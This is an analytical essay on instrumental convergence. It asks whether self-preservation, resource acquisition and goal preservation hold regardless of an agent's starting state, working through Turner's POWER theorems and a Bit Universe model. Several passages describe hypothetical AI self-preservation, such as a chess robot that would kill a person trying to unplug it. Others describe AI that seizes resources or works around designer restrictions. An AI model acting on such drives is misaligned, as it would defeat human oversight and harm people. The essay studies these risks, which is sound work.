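# How an Agent's Starting Situation Shapes Its Convergent Instrumental Behavior

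## The question and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else it wants. An instrumental goal is convergent if agents with most final goals would have reason to pursue it. The usual examples are staying alive, gaining resources and keeping one's goals from changing. AI researchers care about the idea because it seems to let them predict how machines will behave even when nobody knows the machines' final goals.

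Money, for example, helps with most plans, but whether it is worth stopping to earn some depends on a person's situation. A violinist with the rent paid and an audition in the morning has no reason to take a night shift in a warehouse. If she were two months behind on the rent, she might have a very good reason, and so might a neighbor who is also behind and wants to become a chef. The violinist's final goal is the same in both cases, but her resources, her other options that night and what she would give up by working the shift all differ. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow says that a billion dollars might well help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to seek it because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway.

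Does instrumental convergence describe tendencies that capable agents show almost wherever they start, or does a claim of convergence hold only relative to a starting point?

### What Bostrom's thesis covers

The standard wording of the instrumental convergence thesis comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He says some instrumental values are convergent because an agent that attains them is more likely to achieve its goal, across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that "many intelligent agents" will probably pursue them. The range of situations is as much a part of the thesis as the range of goals, though discussions tend to focus on the goals. The thesis does not specify how wide the range of situations is. In Bostrom's 2014 book, as Gallow quotes it, "many intelligent agents" becomes "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent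 agents", so the thesis refers to the agents' circumstances twice.

Bostrom listed five candidates: self-preservation, preservation of final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resource acquisition. He attached conditions to them. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent that arrives after competitors have secured all the resources within reach may have nothing left to colonize. Bostrom also disliked the word "drives", which Stephen Omohundro had used for these tendencies in 2008. He pointed out that nobody would say a person has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one is a fairly convergent goal in contemporary societies. People in a society without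 income tax would not have that goal, whatever their final goals were.

The thesis also relies on an inference from what would help an agent to what it will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separates the two. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The violinist's case illustrates the difference, because extra money would help her on either night but is worth pursuing on only one. Thorstad's own example shows that an agent's other goals can also keep it from pursuing something useful. He has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.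 Since this reluctance comes from his other goals, it would persist when his situation changed.

### What "starting situation" can mean

Even when an observer knows nothing about an agent's final goals, three other things may vary, and writers on convergence have used words like "situation" for all of them.

One is the state of the world when the agent chooses, including what the agent owns or controls. Putting money in the violinist's account, or giving a rival the only mine, changes that state without changing anyone's skills or aims.

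An agent's capability level is how well it can find and carry out plans, which is separate from its starting situation. Two chess players looking at the same position have the same legal moves, but one may see a forced win that the other misses.

An AI system's deployment context consists of its tools, instructions, oversight and time horizon, and the other agents around it. The same language model can answer single questions in a chat window or run for days with access to a company's servers.

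In the mathematical part of the debate, "starting situation" means only the state of the world. The theorems concern agents that always choose the best available plan, so capability is fixed at its maximum. Gallow's counterpart is the decision problem, which consists of the available acts, what each would bring about, and how likely the agent takes the various possibilities to be. Bostrom uses "situations" more loosely, to include the available technology and the presence of rivals. He treats intelligence separately, as what makes an agent more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons. Experiments on language models mostly vary capability and deployment. For instance, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines checkpoints (saved versions) of the language model OLMo-3. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks whose answers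 a program can check. The paper treats convergence as conditional, in that capability and goal-directedness may, under some conditions, make it useful for a system to preserve itself, acquire resources or avoid interruption.

These senses overlap. A supervisor with an off switch belongs to the deployment context, but a modeler can also represent being switched off as one more state the agent might end up in, which makes it part of the world the agent starts in. Capability is harder to treat this way, because an option the agent cannot find is still part of that world.

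### A model with four states

Most of the formal work uses Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probability of each action leading from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, so the description of the current state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as savings or debts.

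Take a household robot with four possible states and no element of chance:

| State | Where the robot can go next |
|---|---|
| Dock | Off, or Hall |
| Hall | Hall again, or Garden |
| Garden | Garden only |
| Off | Off only |

Garden and Off are terminal states, which the robot never leaves once it enters them. Modelers often represent shutdown as a terminal state. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, such as "from Dock go to Hall, from Hall go to Garden". A reward function assigns each state a number, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. Here the reward function serves as the final goal.

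The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a value near 1 describes a patient agent and a value near 0 describes an agent that cares about little beyond the next step. Suppose the robot is at Dock and the rewards are 0.6 for Off, 0.2 for Hall and 0.9 for Garden. It can switch itself off and receive 0.6 at every step, or go through Hall, receiving 0.2 for one step and 0.9 at every step after that. With γ = 0.5, and the first step after Dock at full weight, Off is worth 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 and so on, which comes to 1.2. The route to Garden is worth 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, which comes to 1.1, so the robot does best to switch itself off. With the same map and rewards but γ = 0.9, the totals are 6.0 for Off and 8.3 for the route to Garden, so the robot does best to head for Garden.

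### Why researchers draw reward functions at random

That calculation requires knowing the rewards, but instrumental convergence is of interest when an observer does not know them. Researchers therefore treat the reward function as a random draw and ask how often each action is optimal. Alexander Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, draws every state's reward from the same distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. An action's optimality probability in a given state is the share of reward functions for which the action is optimal from that state.

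The randomness represents the observer's ignorance. As Rohin Shah explained in the December 2019 Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, the agent knows its goal and acts optimally on it, but the people trying to predict its actions do not know the goal. An action is convergent to the extent that they would still expect the agent to take it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) describes what an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can assume. The observer has no reason to favor one outcome over another, so any assignment of values to outcomes should be just as likely as one with the same values in a different order. The observer also cannot rule out any assignment in advance. Tarsney assigns utilities to final outcomes rather than rewards to states, but the same reasoning applies to rewards.

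The robot example shows the effect of the first assumption. The numbers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 can be assigned to Off, Hall and Garden in six ways. For a very patient robot, only the state where it finally stays matters, and in four of the six assignments the 0.9 goes to Hall or Garden. Going to Hall is therefore best in two-thirds of the assignments, and the same holds for any three different numbers.

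If every reward is instead drawn independently, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, the optimality probability of going from Dock to Hall is exactly 1/2 + γ/6. A robot that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) is equally likely to prefer Off or Hall. As γ rises, the chance to move on to Garden counts for more, and the probability rises towards two-thirds. This result applies only to a robot at Dock. At Hall, staying and moving on are each optimal half the time for any value of γ, and at Garden the robot has no choice to make.

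The choice of distribution over reward functions can change how often an action is optimal. Turner gives a small graph in which two routes are each optimal for half of reward functions when all rewards are equally likely. Under a distribution that favors high rewards, one of the routes is optimal for up to about 54 percent of reward functions, depending on γ. Another worry is that developers don't pick AI systems' goals at random. Gallow calls it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want, then sets the concern aside to see what follows without it.

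Gallow also says that he knows a very natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's possible desires, but none for the decisions it might face. An observer can thus average over unknown goals with some justification, but averaging over unknown starting situations would require a list of all possible situations and a weight for each, and no obvious list exists. Some of Gallow's results hold in every decision an agent could face, but for the others he has to specify the kind of decision.

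### The objection of December 2019

Turner's paper set out to prove that optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve goals in general. In the discussion around it, a researcher he does not name objected that instrumental convergence should not depend on the state of the world. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), posted on the Alignment Forum on 20 December, Turner thought the idea behind the objection was that a power-seeking agent should always head for the powerful states, wherever it starts.

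He replied that this is usually true but not literally true, because some powerful states are too far out of the way to be worth reaching. He gave the example of a student for whom trade school offers more power than college but is still the wrong first step for most careers. In his words, "the best course of action depends on where you start out." Because of this example, he gave up hope of a theorem that agents seek whichever future states hold the most resources or power. He still thought there was a good chance of proving a version that begins "starting from a given state".

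Turner also used the same post to correct himself. Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, had pointed out that he was reading more into one of his theorems than it supported, and he softened the language of his earlier announcement. As far as he knew, none of the proofs was wrong. Later, in the comments, a reader wondered how an agent with limited farsightedness would behave, and Turner distinguished two meanings of the word. In the theorems, farsightedness is the discount rate, which is how much the agent cares about later rewards. The more intuitive meaning is how many steps ahead the agent can plan, and he agreed that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent limited in that way. The theorems don't cover this second meaning, which concerns capability.

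Four positions on the question have since taken shape:

- On the fixed-drive view, which goes back to Omohundro, capable agents tend towards the same instrumental behaviors almost wherever they start.
- On the state-relative view, which Turner's reply expresses, a claim of convergence is complete only when it names the state the agent starts from.
- Tarsney holds that one can rank some situations by the power they offer, regardless of the path that led to them, but that many pairs of situations have no such ranking unless one knows something about the agent's goals.
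- Skeptics such as Gallow and Thorstad hold that what an agent will pursue depends so heavily on its options, its costs and the rest of its goals that the existing arguments for convergence give little support to predictions of catastrophe.

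## The view that convergent behaviors are fixed drives

The case for fixed drives usually starts with Omohundro's example of a chess robot. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that certain drives will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". In a 2008 conference talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he applied the argument to a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

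Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on how the robot works. He defines an intelligent system as anything that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it consists of neural networks or a theorem prover. The drives are supposed to follow from having a goal and being good at pursuing it.

### Omohundro's argument, drive by drive

The drive to self-improvement depends on the agent having a long future. A robot that finds a faster way to search for moves does the work once and plays better in every later game. This assumes that the robot can change itself and will play enough games to justify the effort. A robot due to be scrapped after its next game would gain little from a redesign. Self-modification is also risky, because a careless change could leave the robot with slightly different goals. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study their own design first and to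 spell out their goals as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number.

Omohundro argues that rationality helps an agent avoid waste. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards, and other agents can exploit the inconsistency for profit. A theorem from economics implies that an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it maximizes expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Competition and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that others are already exploiting. A self-improving system could look for all of them in advance, and Omohundro thinks it would have an incentive to do so if the repairs didn't take too many resources. The drive therefore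 depends on how the resources needed for the repairs compare with the losses the agent expects without them.

An agent has reason to preserve its goals because it judges its plans by the goals it has now. If someone persuades a book-loving agent to love burning books, its future actions will work against what it currently wants. This reasoning holds only if the agent's later choices will affect whether its present goals are achieved.

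The argument for self-protection is similar. An unplugged robot can't win any more games, so almost any plan in which it stays on scores higher. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it will form the subgoal of stopping him permanently, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. This conclusion depends heavily on the robot having only one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, so the argument needs assumptions about the other goals and their relative weights.

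The drive to acquire resources rests on the broadest premise, which is that almost every goal requires some space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and an agent with more of them can usually do better. Omohundro adds that resources are worth more the earlier an agent gets them, because it can use them for longer and keep rivals from using them. He infers that agents will explore, eventually in space, and that they will use trade, manipulation or force to get what others own unless their goals give them a reason not to. A related drive, efficiency, is to make better use of the resources an agent already has.

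### What "unless counteracted" means

Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A tendency can be present without showing in behavior. A chess robot that never takes anyone's money is therefore not a counterexample by itself, because something may be counteracting the drive.

Omohundro focuses mostly on the agent's own goals. He wants designers to include cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. He doubts that simple barriers will work. If designers deny a system access to its own code, he says, it will treat the restriction as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion to modifying itself, it may build another agent to do the modified computations. In these examples, the situation affects how the agent improves itself, but not its drive to improve.

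The strength of the fixed-drive view depends on what "explicitly" counteracting a drive means. The violinist with the rent paid turns down the night shift because the extra money isn't worth working the night, not because anyone has counteracted her drive to earn. If ordinary tradeoffs like this count as counteraction, then "the drive is always present" means only that agents take resources when it is worth their while, which is also part of the state-relative view. The fixed-drive view is bolder if it means that agents show these behaviors in nearly every situation except where someone has deliberately given them a reason not to.

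Omohundro supports this bolder claim by arguing that agents do not stay where they start. He expects almost every sufficiently powerful system to converge on the same architecture through learning and self-improvement, and he describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" towards which self-improving systems move as they gain resources. An agent with few resources and little skill may at first behave differently from one with more of both, but if each can use what it has to get a little more, both will end up behaving in much the same way. This is the best reason to discount the starting state, but it applies only if the agent can take a first step towards gaining more. The household robot that starts in Garden cannot, because it can never leave that state.

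### Bostrom's five values and their conditions

Bostrom listed his five convergent values in the 2012 paper and kept the list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He gives much the same reasons as Omohundro but attaches more conditions to them.

Bostrom says self-preservation is useful to an agent whose goal extends into the future, and even then only "under a fairly wide range of conditions". Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Its goals can still be pursued as long as something that shares them continues to exist, so Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than self-preservation.

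Bostrom nearly contradicts Omohundro's argument for rationality when he discusses cognitive enhancement. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but it loses little by leaving the inconsistencies alone if it expects to meet no such bookmaker or refuses all bets, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Bostrom sees no general reason for agents to seek mental improvements they have no use for. He does think enhancement would be enormously valuable to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, because a little more intelligence might decide whether it gets to shape the whole future.

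The value of a technology also depends on the agent and its situation. Mechanized looms produced more cloth for less work, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods may have had good reasons to oppose them. Bostrom's firmest claim concerns what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world by itself. He thinks a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world. But he also lists reasons it might leave a technology undeveloped. The technology might never be useful, it might require too much investment for an agent that heavily discounts the future, or it might make the singleton less stable, for example by helping rebels against a world government.

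Bostrom's case for resource acquisition relies on advanced technology. An agent that could build self-replicating space probes could start colonizing much of the observable universe by launching just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could then use distant matter for defenses and for computers that work out how best to run the planet. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might gather resources indefinitely to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as it gave up nothing by doing so and had nothing better to do. Without such technology, Bostrom says, agents may often find that further acquisition isn't worth the resources it takes, and the same may be true of agents facing equally powerful competitors. He adds that the possibility of powerful rivals complicates all of these instrumental reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands.

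Bostrom therefore comes close to a fixed-drive view for one kind of agent, a superintelligent singleton with mature technology, and is much more cautious about other agents. In his closing example, a superintelligence that wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produces the most digits. If its situation changed so that destroying humanity would produce more, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal would be the same. If powerful AI systems are likely to become singletons, the difference between Bostrom and Omohundro may not matter much in the long run, but it matters a great deal for systems that are nowhere near that position.

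### A model of an agent that takes resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to give Omohundro's claims a mathematical basis. Both were affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Their model is useful here because it explicitly represents what the agent starts with.

The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. The agent begins with a stock of resources. At every step it decides how much of the stock to assign to each region and what to do there. Some actions require particular resources, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent can use whatever it gains in one region in another. It assigns a utility to each region's final state and always picks a plan that makes the sum of these utilities as high as possible.

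An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility for it, so anything it does there is purely instrumental. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan within a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Their example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which take energy to build and return that energy later. Their formal definition is stricter than this example, because every step has to return what it used.

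They prove three theorems:

- Suppose the agent has an optimal plan, is indifferent to some region, and could have a cheap lunch there using only resources that the optimal plan leaves idle. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region.
- Suppose also that those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
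- The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, provided that what it gains elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

The agent's starting endowment affects the second theorem because it determines how much the agent can achieve without touching the region. An agent that starts with many resources may already be able to do everything it wants. The endowment also determines whether the agent has the resources that the lunch requires up front. If extraction uses up more resources than it yields, the plan does not count as a lunch.

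A small case built on the paper's example, the Bit Universe, shows both effects. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions, Home and Away, with four cells each. The agent scores a point for every 1 in Home, where all the cells start as 0. It is indifferent to Away, where no cells have been burned. In two of the cases below, the agent must also use some energy before it can act in Away. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest modeling space travel in a similar way.

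| Starting energy | Toll to reach Away | Best score without Away | Best score using Away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | The agent strips Away |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | The agent gains nothing by stripping Away |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | The agent leaves Away alone |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | The agent strips Away |

The agent's goal and skill are the same in every row. With no energy and no toll, an agent that stays at Home has to burn two of its four cells to turn the other two into 1s. Burning Away's four cells lets it turn all of Home into 1s, so it strips Away completely, even though it is indifferent to what happens there. If it starts with four units of energy, it can fill Home with 1s from its own store and has no reason to prefer either stripping Away or leaving it alone. With no energy and a toll of three, it would have to burn three of Home's cells to reach Away, leaving only one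 to improve. With the same toll and three units of energy, it can cover the toll from its own store, and taking Away's resources is worthwhile again.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their Bit Universe result holds from almost any starting configuration. They say the agent will burn all or all but one of the cells in a region it is indifferent to, as long as the other regions together contain at least as many 0s as that region has cells. Home's four 0s meet this condition, but in the second row the agent can leave Away untouched and still get the best possible score. Their proof works only if the agent starts with at most one unit of stored energy, a condition they do not state.

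A defender of fixed drives can reply that the agent in the second row has unusually small goals. If it also cared about a second region like Home, its best score would be 6 without Away and 8 with it, so it would strip Away instead. An agent whose goals could absorb any amount of energy would always have a use for more. The argument for taking resources almost everywhere is therefore strongest for agents that have very large goals and can easily get new resources.

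Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Earth's resources would be easy enough to access that an agent would gain by taking them. They cite about 10 million joules of sunlight per square meter of land per day, plus an average of about 100 million joules of chemical energy per square meter stored in plants and other living matter. Space contains far more energy, but they argue that an agent could take both, and would have reason to strip Earth if doing so yielded more than it used. This is a good reply to the idea that powerful machines would simply go elsewhere. It is weaker for an agent with few resources, since its first unit of energy may yield more somewhere else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also accept that an agent may trade with people if trade is the easiest way to get what people have, which they consider a reasonable assumption only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as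 a whole.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the first two theorems are unsurprising, because everybody knows that an agent indifferent to people may treat them badly. He also notes that designers could give heavy weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then move resources into it. That would stop the agent from stripping people for energy, but it might not give them what they want. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about a region fills it with as many 1s as it can, whether or not the 1s help the residents.

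The model supports only part of Omohundro's list. It covers resource acquisition well, but it treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on, so it has no natural way to represent the agent being damaged or switched off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say self-preservation can be added only crudely, for instance through a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states. The model also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, and they say it cannot show when a more limited agent would begin to behave this way.

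### When an agent gains by changing its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both acknowledged from the start that goal preservation has exceptions. Omohundro gave three in his 2008 talk. First, an agent might have a goal about its own utility function, such as wanting the stored function to have the value zero. Second, storing the function might take so much room that the agent does better to delete the parts it never expects to use. Third, in an example he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent can deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would leave it worse off, and letting them see that desire.

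The same reasoning applies to bargains. Suppose a mining robot that wants only ore can dig up 10 tons alone, or 30 tons with a borrowed drill. The drill's owner asks for half of the 30 tons. Once the robot has the drill, it would do best to keep all the ore, so an owner who can read its goals will refuse to lend. If the robot first gives itself the final goal of keeping its promises, it gets the drill and ends up with 15 tons, so changing its goals serves its original goal. Bostrom describes agents that use such visible changes to enforce deals with one another, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a similar example of an agent that makes itself always honor contracts. The change helps only if the other side can verify it and nothing less drastic, such as an enforceable contract, would work.

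*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that many kinds of AI might add similar components to their utility functions for game-theoretic reasons. If so, changing one's goals could be a convergent behavior among agents that can inspect one another, while a solitary agent would have no such reason.

In 2013 Omohundro still called the situations in which systems want to change their utility functions "rare and artificial", but he then described some fairly ordinary ways to get a system to accept a change. A very poor system might let a marketer pay it to adopt the goal of promoting his products. A system defeated in war would rather accept changes that keep some of its original goals than be destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to stay out of prison. All three would presumably refuse if they were richer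 or stronger. These cases are hard to reconcile with a drive that holds almost wherever an agent starts, because each system accepts the change due to its weak position, without anyone having given it a goal that opposes the drive.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue more generally, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow is skeptical of most of Bostrom's list but finds some support for goal preservation.

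### What the view predicts

Defenders of the view expect differences between agents to matter less as the agents become more capable. The GreaterWrong article *Instrumental convergence* calls a strategy convergent if the best policies for most simply describable goals would include it, whether the goal is to make paperclips or to keep a button pressed. It adds that agreement should increase with skill, since two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way. However, both engines start from the same position, so the comparison supports convergence among skilled agents that share a starting state but leaves open whether they would converge from different ones. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares AI systems to drivers, almost all of whom need to stop for fuel sometimes, wherever they are going. That is true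 over a long enough journey, but a driver with a full tank and a short trip doesn't need to stop.

A better test would give several equally skilled agents the same goals but different starting positions, some rich, some poor and some closely supervised. If Omohundro is right, their behavior should become more similar as they improve themselves. Supervised agents should look for ways around their restrictions, and should start acquiring resources without further training once those restrictions are lifted. On the state-relative view, the agents could keep behaving differently as long as their options differed, even if none had been given a goal that counteracted a drive.

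## The view that convergence depends on the starting state

Turner defines power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Power in this sense covers much of the usual list of instrumental goals, since money, computers and continued existence all help an agent get what it wants. Tarsney thinks one could argue that every plausible convergent instrumental goal is a form of power or contributes to it, though his own argument doesn't rely on this.

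In a December 2019 correction, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, gave up on a theorem that agents head for whichever future states hold the most power. If the theorem had held, an observer could have predicted which of two states an agent would head for by comparing the resources available in each, without knowing where the agent started. The story of the student choosing a school shows that this prediction can fail, because how much a state offers is a different measure from how many agents would choose it.

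### POWER and optimality probability

POWER, in capitals, is Turner's formal measure of this ability. Suppose an agent is in some state, receives a goal at random, and pursues it perfectly. POWER measures how well it will do on average:

POWER of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × (average optimal value of the state − average reward of the state itself)

The optimal value of a state under one reward function is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting there. The formula averages this value over all the reward functions the agent might have, then subtracts the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot avoid being there. The totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor (1 − γ)/γ converts them into something like a reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

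Suppose the household robot's reward in each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In Garden or Off the robot has no choices left, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. At Hall it can settle in the better of Hall and Garden, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. At Dock its POWER is 2/3 if it is very impatient and rises towards 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, as it becomes more patient.

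Turner considered counting the states an agent can reach, but a count leaves out how long the agent can stay in them. An agent that can stay in a good state has more control than one that can only pass through it. POWER accounts for this and for how long the agent must wait for its options. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can choose between two final states now, or wait one step and choose among three. With uniform rewards, having three options later gives more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

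Optimality probability is defined for actions rather than states. It depends only on how many reward functions make an action optimal, not on how much better the action is than the alternatives. At Dock, optimality probability and POWER agree, because going to Hall leads to more POWER than switching off and is also optimal for more reward functions. The theorem Turner gave up on would have required them to agree everywhere.

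### The student who skips trade school

Rohin Shah suggested the story of the student. It has three careers, which need names here:

| State | Where the student can go next |
|---|---|
| Fork | Trade school, or college |
| Trade school | Electrician, or college |
| College | Accountant, or teacher |
| Any career | The same career, for good |

Each step takes a year. Only careers give a reward, and each career's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1.

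From the fork, a student can become an electrician in two years through trade school. Becoming an accountant or a teacher takes two years through college, but three if the student goes to trade school first. Students who like the electrician's job best should go to trade school, and everyone else should go straight to college. Each career is equally likely to be the favorite, so trade school first is optimal for 1/3 of reward functions and college first for 2/3. This holds for any γ between 0 and 1, because even a very patient student would rather not wait an extra year.

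Let *e* be the electrician's reward and *m* the reward of the better of the two college careers. A student at college can have *m* from next year on, so the POWER of college is the average of *m*, the larger of two draws, which is 2/3. A student at trade school can take *e* next year or *m* a year later, when it is worth only γ*m*. The POWER of trade school is therefore the average of the larger of *e* and γ*m*.

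If γ*m* equals *x*, the larger of *x* and a uniform draw averages (1 + *x*²)/2. The average of *m*² is 1/2, so the average of *x*² is γ²/2, and the POWER of trade school is 1/2 + γ²/4. This exceeds college's POWER of 2/3 when γ is above about 0.816. At γ = 0.9, for example, trade school has a POWER of 0.70 and college 0.67, yet two-thirds of students should go straight to college.

Turner points out that optimal policies from a fixed starting state may lead more directly to their destinations, as they do for most students here. POWER can still favor the detour through trade school because it averages how much each student gains or loses. At γ = 0.9, the third of students who most want to be electricians gain an average of 0.25 by choosing trade school over college, because college has no route to their favorite career. The other two-thirds lose only about 0.07 on average, because they can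 still transfer. The gains outweigh the losses, so trade school has the higher mean even though most students should avoid it.

Turner notes that someone about to parachute into this environment, without yet knowing their randomly drawn goal, should land in the state with the most POWER. The student at the fork, however, already has a goal and can go directly to the right school. If students found out which career suited them only after arriving at a school, those with γ above 0.816 should all choose trade school. The idea that agents head for powerful states is therefore more accurate for agents that don't yet know what they will want.

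### What Shah and Kosoy noticed

Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with how Turner had interpreted the last theorem in his paper. That theorem divides the POWER of the starting state among the routes leading out of it. Each route contributes the value it yields, added up over only the reward functions for which it is the best route. With uniform rewards, if the routes through one state contribute 100 times as much POWER as the routes through another, the best route is at least 50 times as likely to go through the first state as through the second. Turner took this to show that farsighted agents will usually acquire resources and avoid being deactivated.

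However, a route's contribution already depends on how often the route is optimal. For a very patient student, the fork has a POWER of about 3/4, which is the sum of 1/2 from going to college first and 1/4 from going to trade school first. College contributes twice as much because it is the best choice twice as often. An observer would have to know where students go before calculating the contributions, so the contributions can't help predict where they will go. Turner called the result "a bit tautological" because both sides of the relationship depend on the same unknown quantity.

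In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Shah explained why the theorem gives only a bound. Agents that choose one route may average higher rewards than agents that choose another, so a route's share of the POWER can differ from its share of the reward functions. In the career example, the shares happen to match because both groups of students average a reward of 3/4.

Trade school therefore has more POWER, but it contributes less to the POWER of a student at the fork. A school's POWER is the same wherever the student starts, but its contribution depends on the starting state.

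This is also a problem for the theorem Turner still hoped to prove, that "starting from a given state" an agent tends to seek states with more control over the future. The career example specifies a starting state, yet most students still choose the school with less POWER. Predicting the choice correctly also requires accounting for how quickly the agent can reach each option from the start, or ruling out environments with this kind of detour. Turner's later symmetry theorems rule out such environments by placing conditions on the available options.

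### The same careers from other starting points

The results depend on where the student starts, even if the careers, their rewards and the discount rate stay the same. For example, some students might live in a town where trade school is the only option after high school, while others might already be at college and unable to go back.

| Starting point | Share of reward functions for which the best plan includes trade school |
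|---|---|
| Town with only a trade school | All |
| Fork | One-third |
| College | None |

Trade school has the same POWER in every row. Students in the town all go to trade school whatever career they want, so a researcher who studied only the town might conclude that students have a drive to attend it, though someone studying only the college would find no sign of that drive.

Starting at trade school has a subtler effect. A student there should go on to college if γ*m* is greater than *e*, which is true for 2γ/3 of reward functions. At γ = 0.9 this is 60 percent, compared with 67 percent who should choose college from the fork. About one student in 15 slightly prefers accounting or teaching, but not by enough to wait another year for it, and so ends up in a different career than they would have chosen from the fork with the same goals.

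Turner's paper introduces instrumental convergence with a traveler who wants to reach a randomly chosen point on Earth as quickly as possible and probably begins by driving to the nearest airport. This example also assumes a particular starting point, since the traveler would not drive to an airport if they were already at one or were sailing in the middle of the Pacific.

### When the detour costs nothing

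Most students skip trade school because going there first would delay their preferred career by a year. Suppose they care only about their average reward per year over an unlimited future, so that a delay of one year makes no difference. Going to trade school first is then at least as good as going to college first for every student, because trade school leads to all three careers. It is strictly better for the third who want to be electricians, and the two options are equally good for the other two-thirds.

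This differs from having γ very close to 1. At γ = 0.999, the students who prefer a college career lose less than a thousandth, on average, by going to trade school first, but that is still a loss, so college first remains optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The share for which trade school is optimal stays at one-third until the loss from the detour is exactly zero, when it jumps to 100%. Optimality probability alone therefore does not show whether agents have strong reasons to avoid a detour or whether it barely matters to them.

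The tolls in the Bit Universe had a similar effect. In both models, the resources or options at the destination are worth pursuing only if the agent can reach them from where it is without giving up too much. A framework like Tarsney's, which assigns utilities to final outcomes, can also represent this loss by treating a career that begins late as a different outcome from the same career begun on time.

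### The counterexample in the published paper

The published version of Turner's paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, includes a similar counterexample in Appendix B. From the starting state, an agent can go north to a state whose POWER approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, or northeast to a state whose POWER approaches 2/3. Going north has an optimality probability of 1/3 and going northeast has one of 2/3, so fewer reward functions favor the action that seeks more POWER.

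The numbers are the same as for a very patient student at the fork, but the reward assumptions differ. In the Appendix B proof, every state has a reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution, including states the agent only passes through. In the career example, the schools give no reward.

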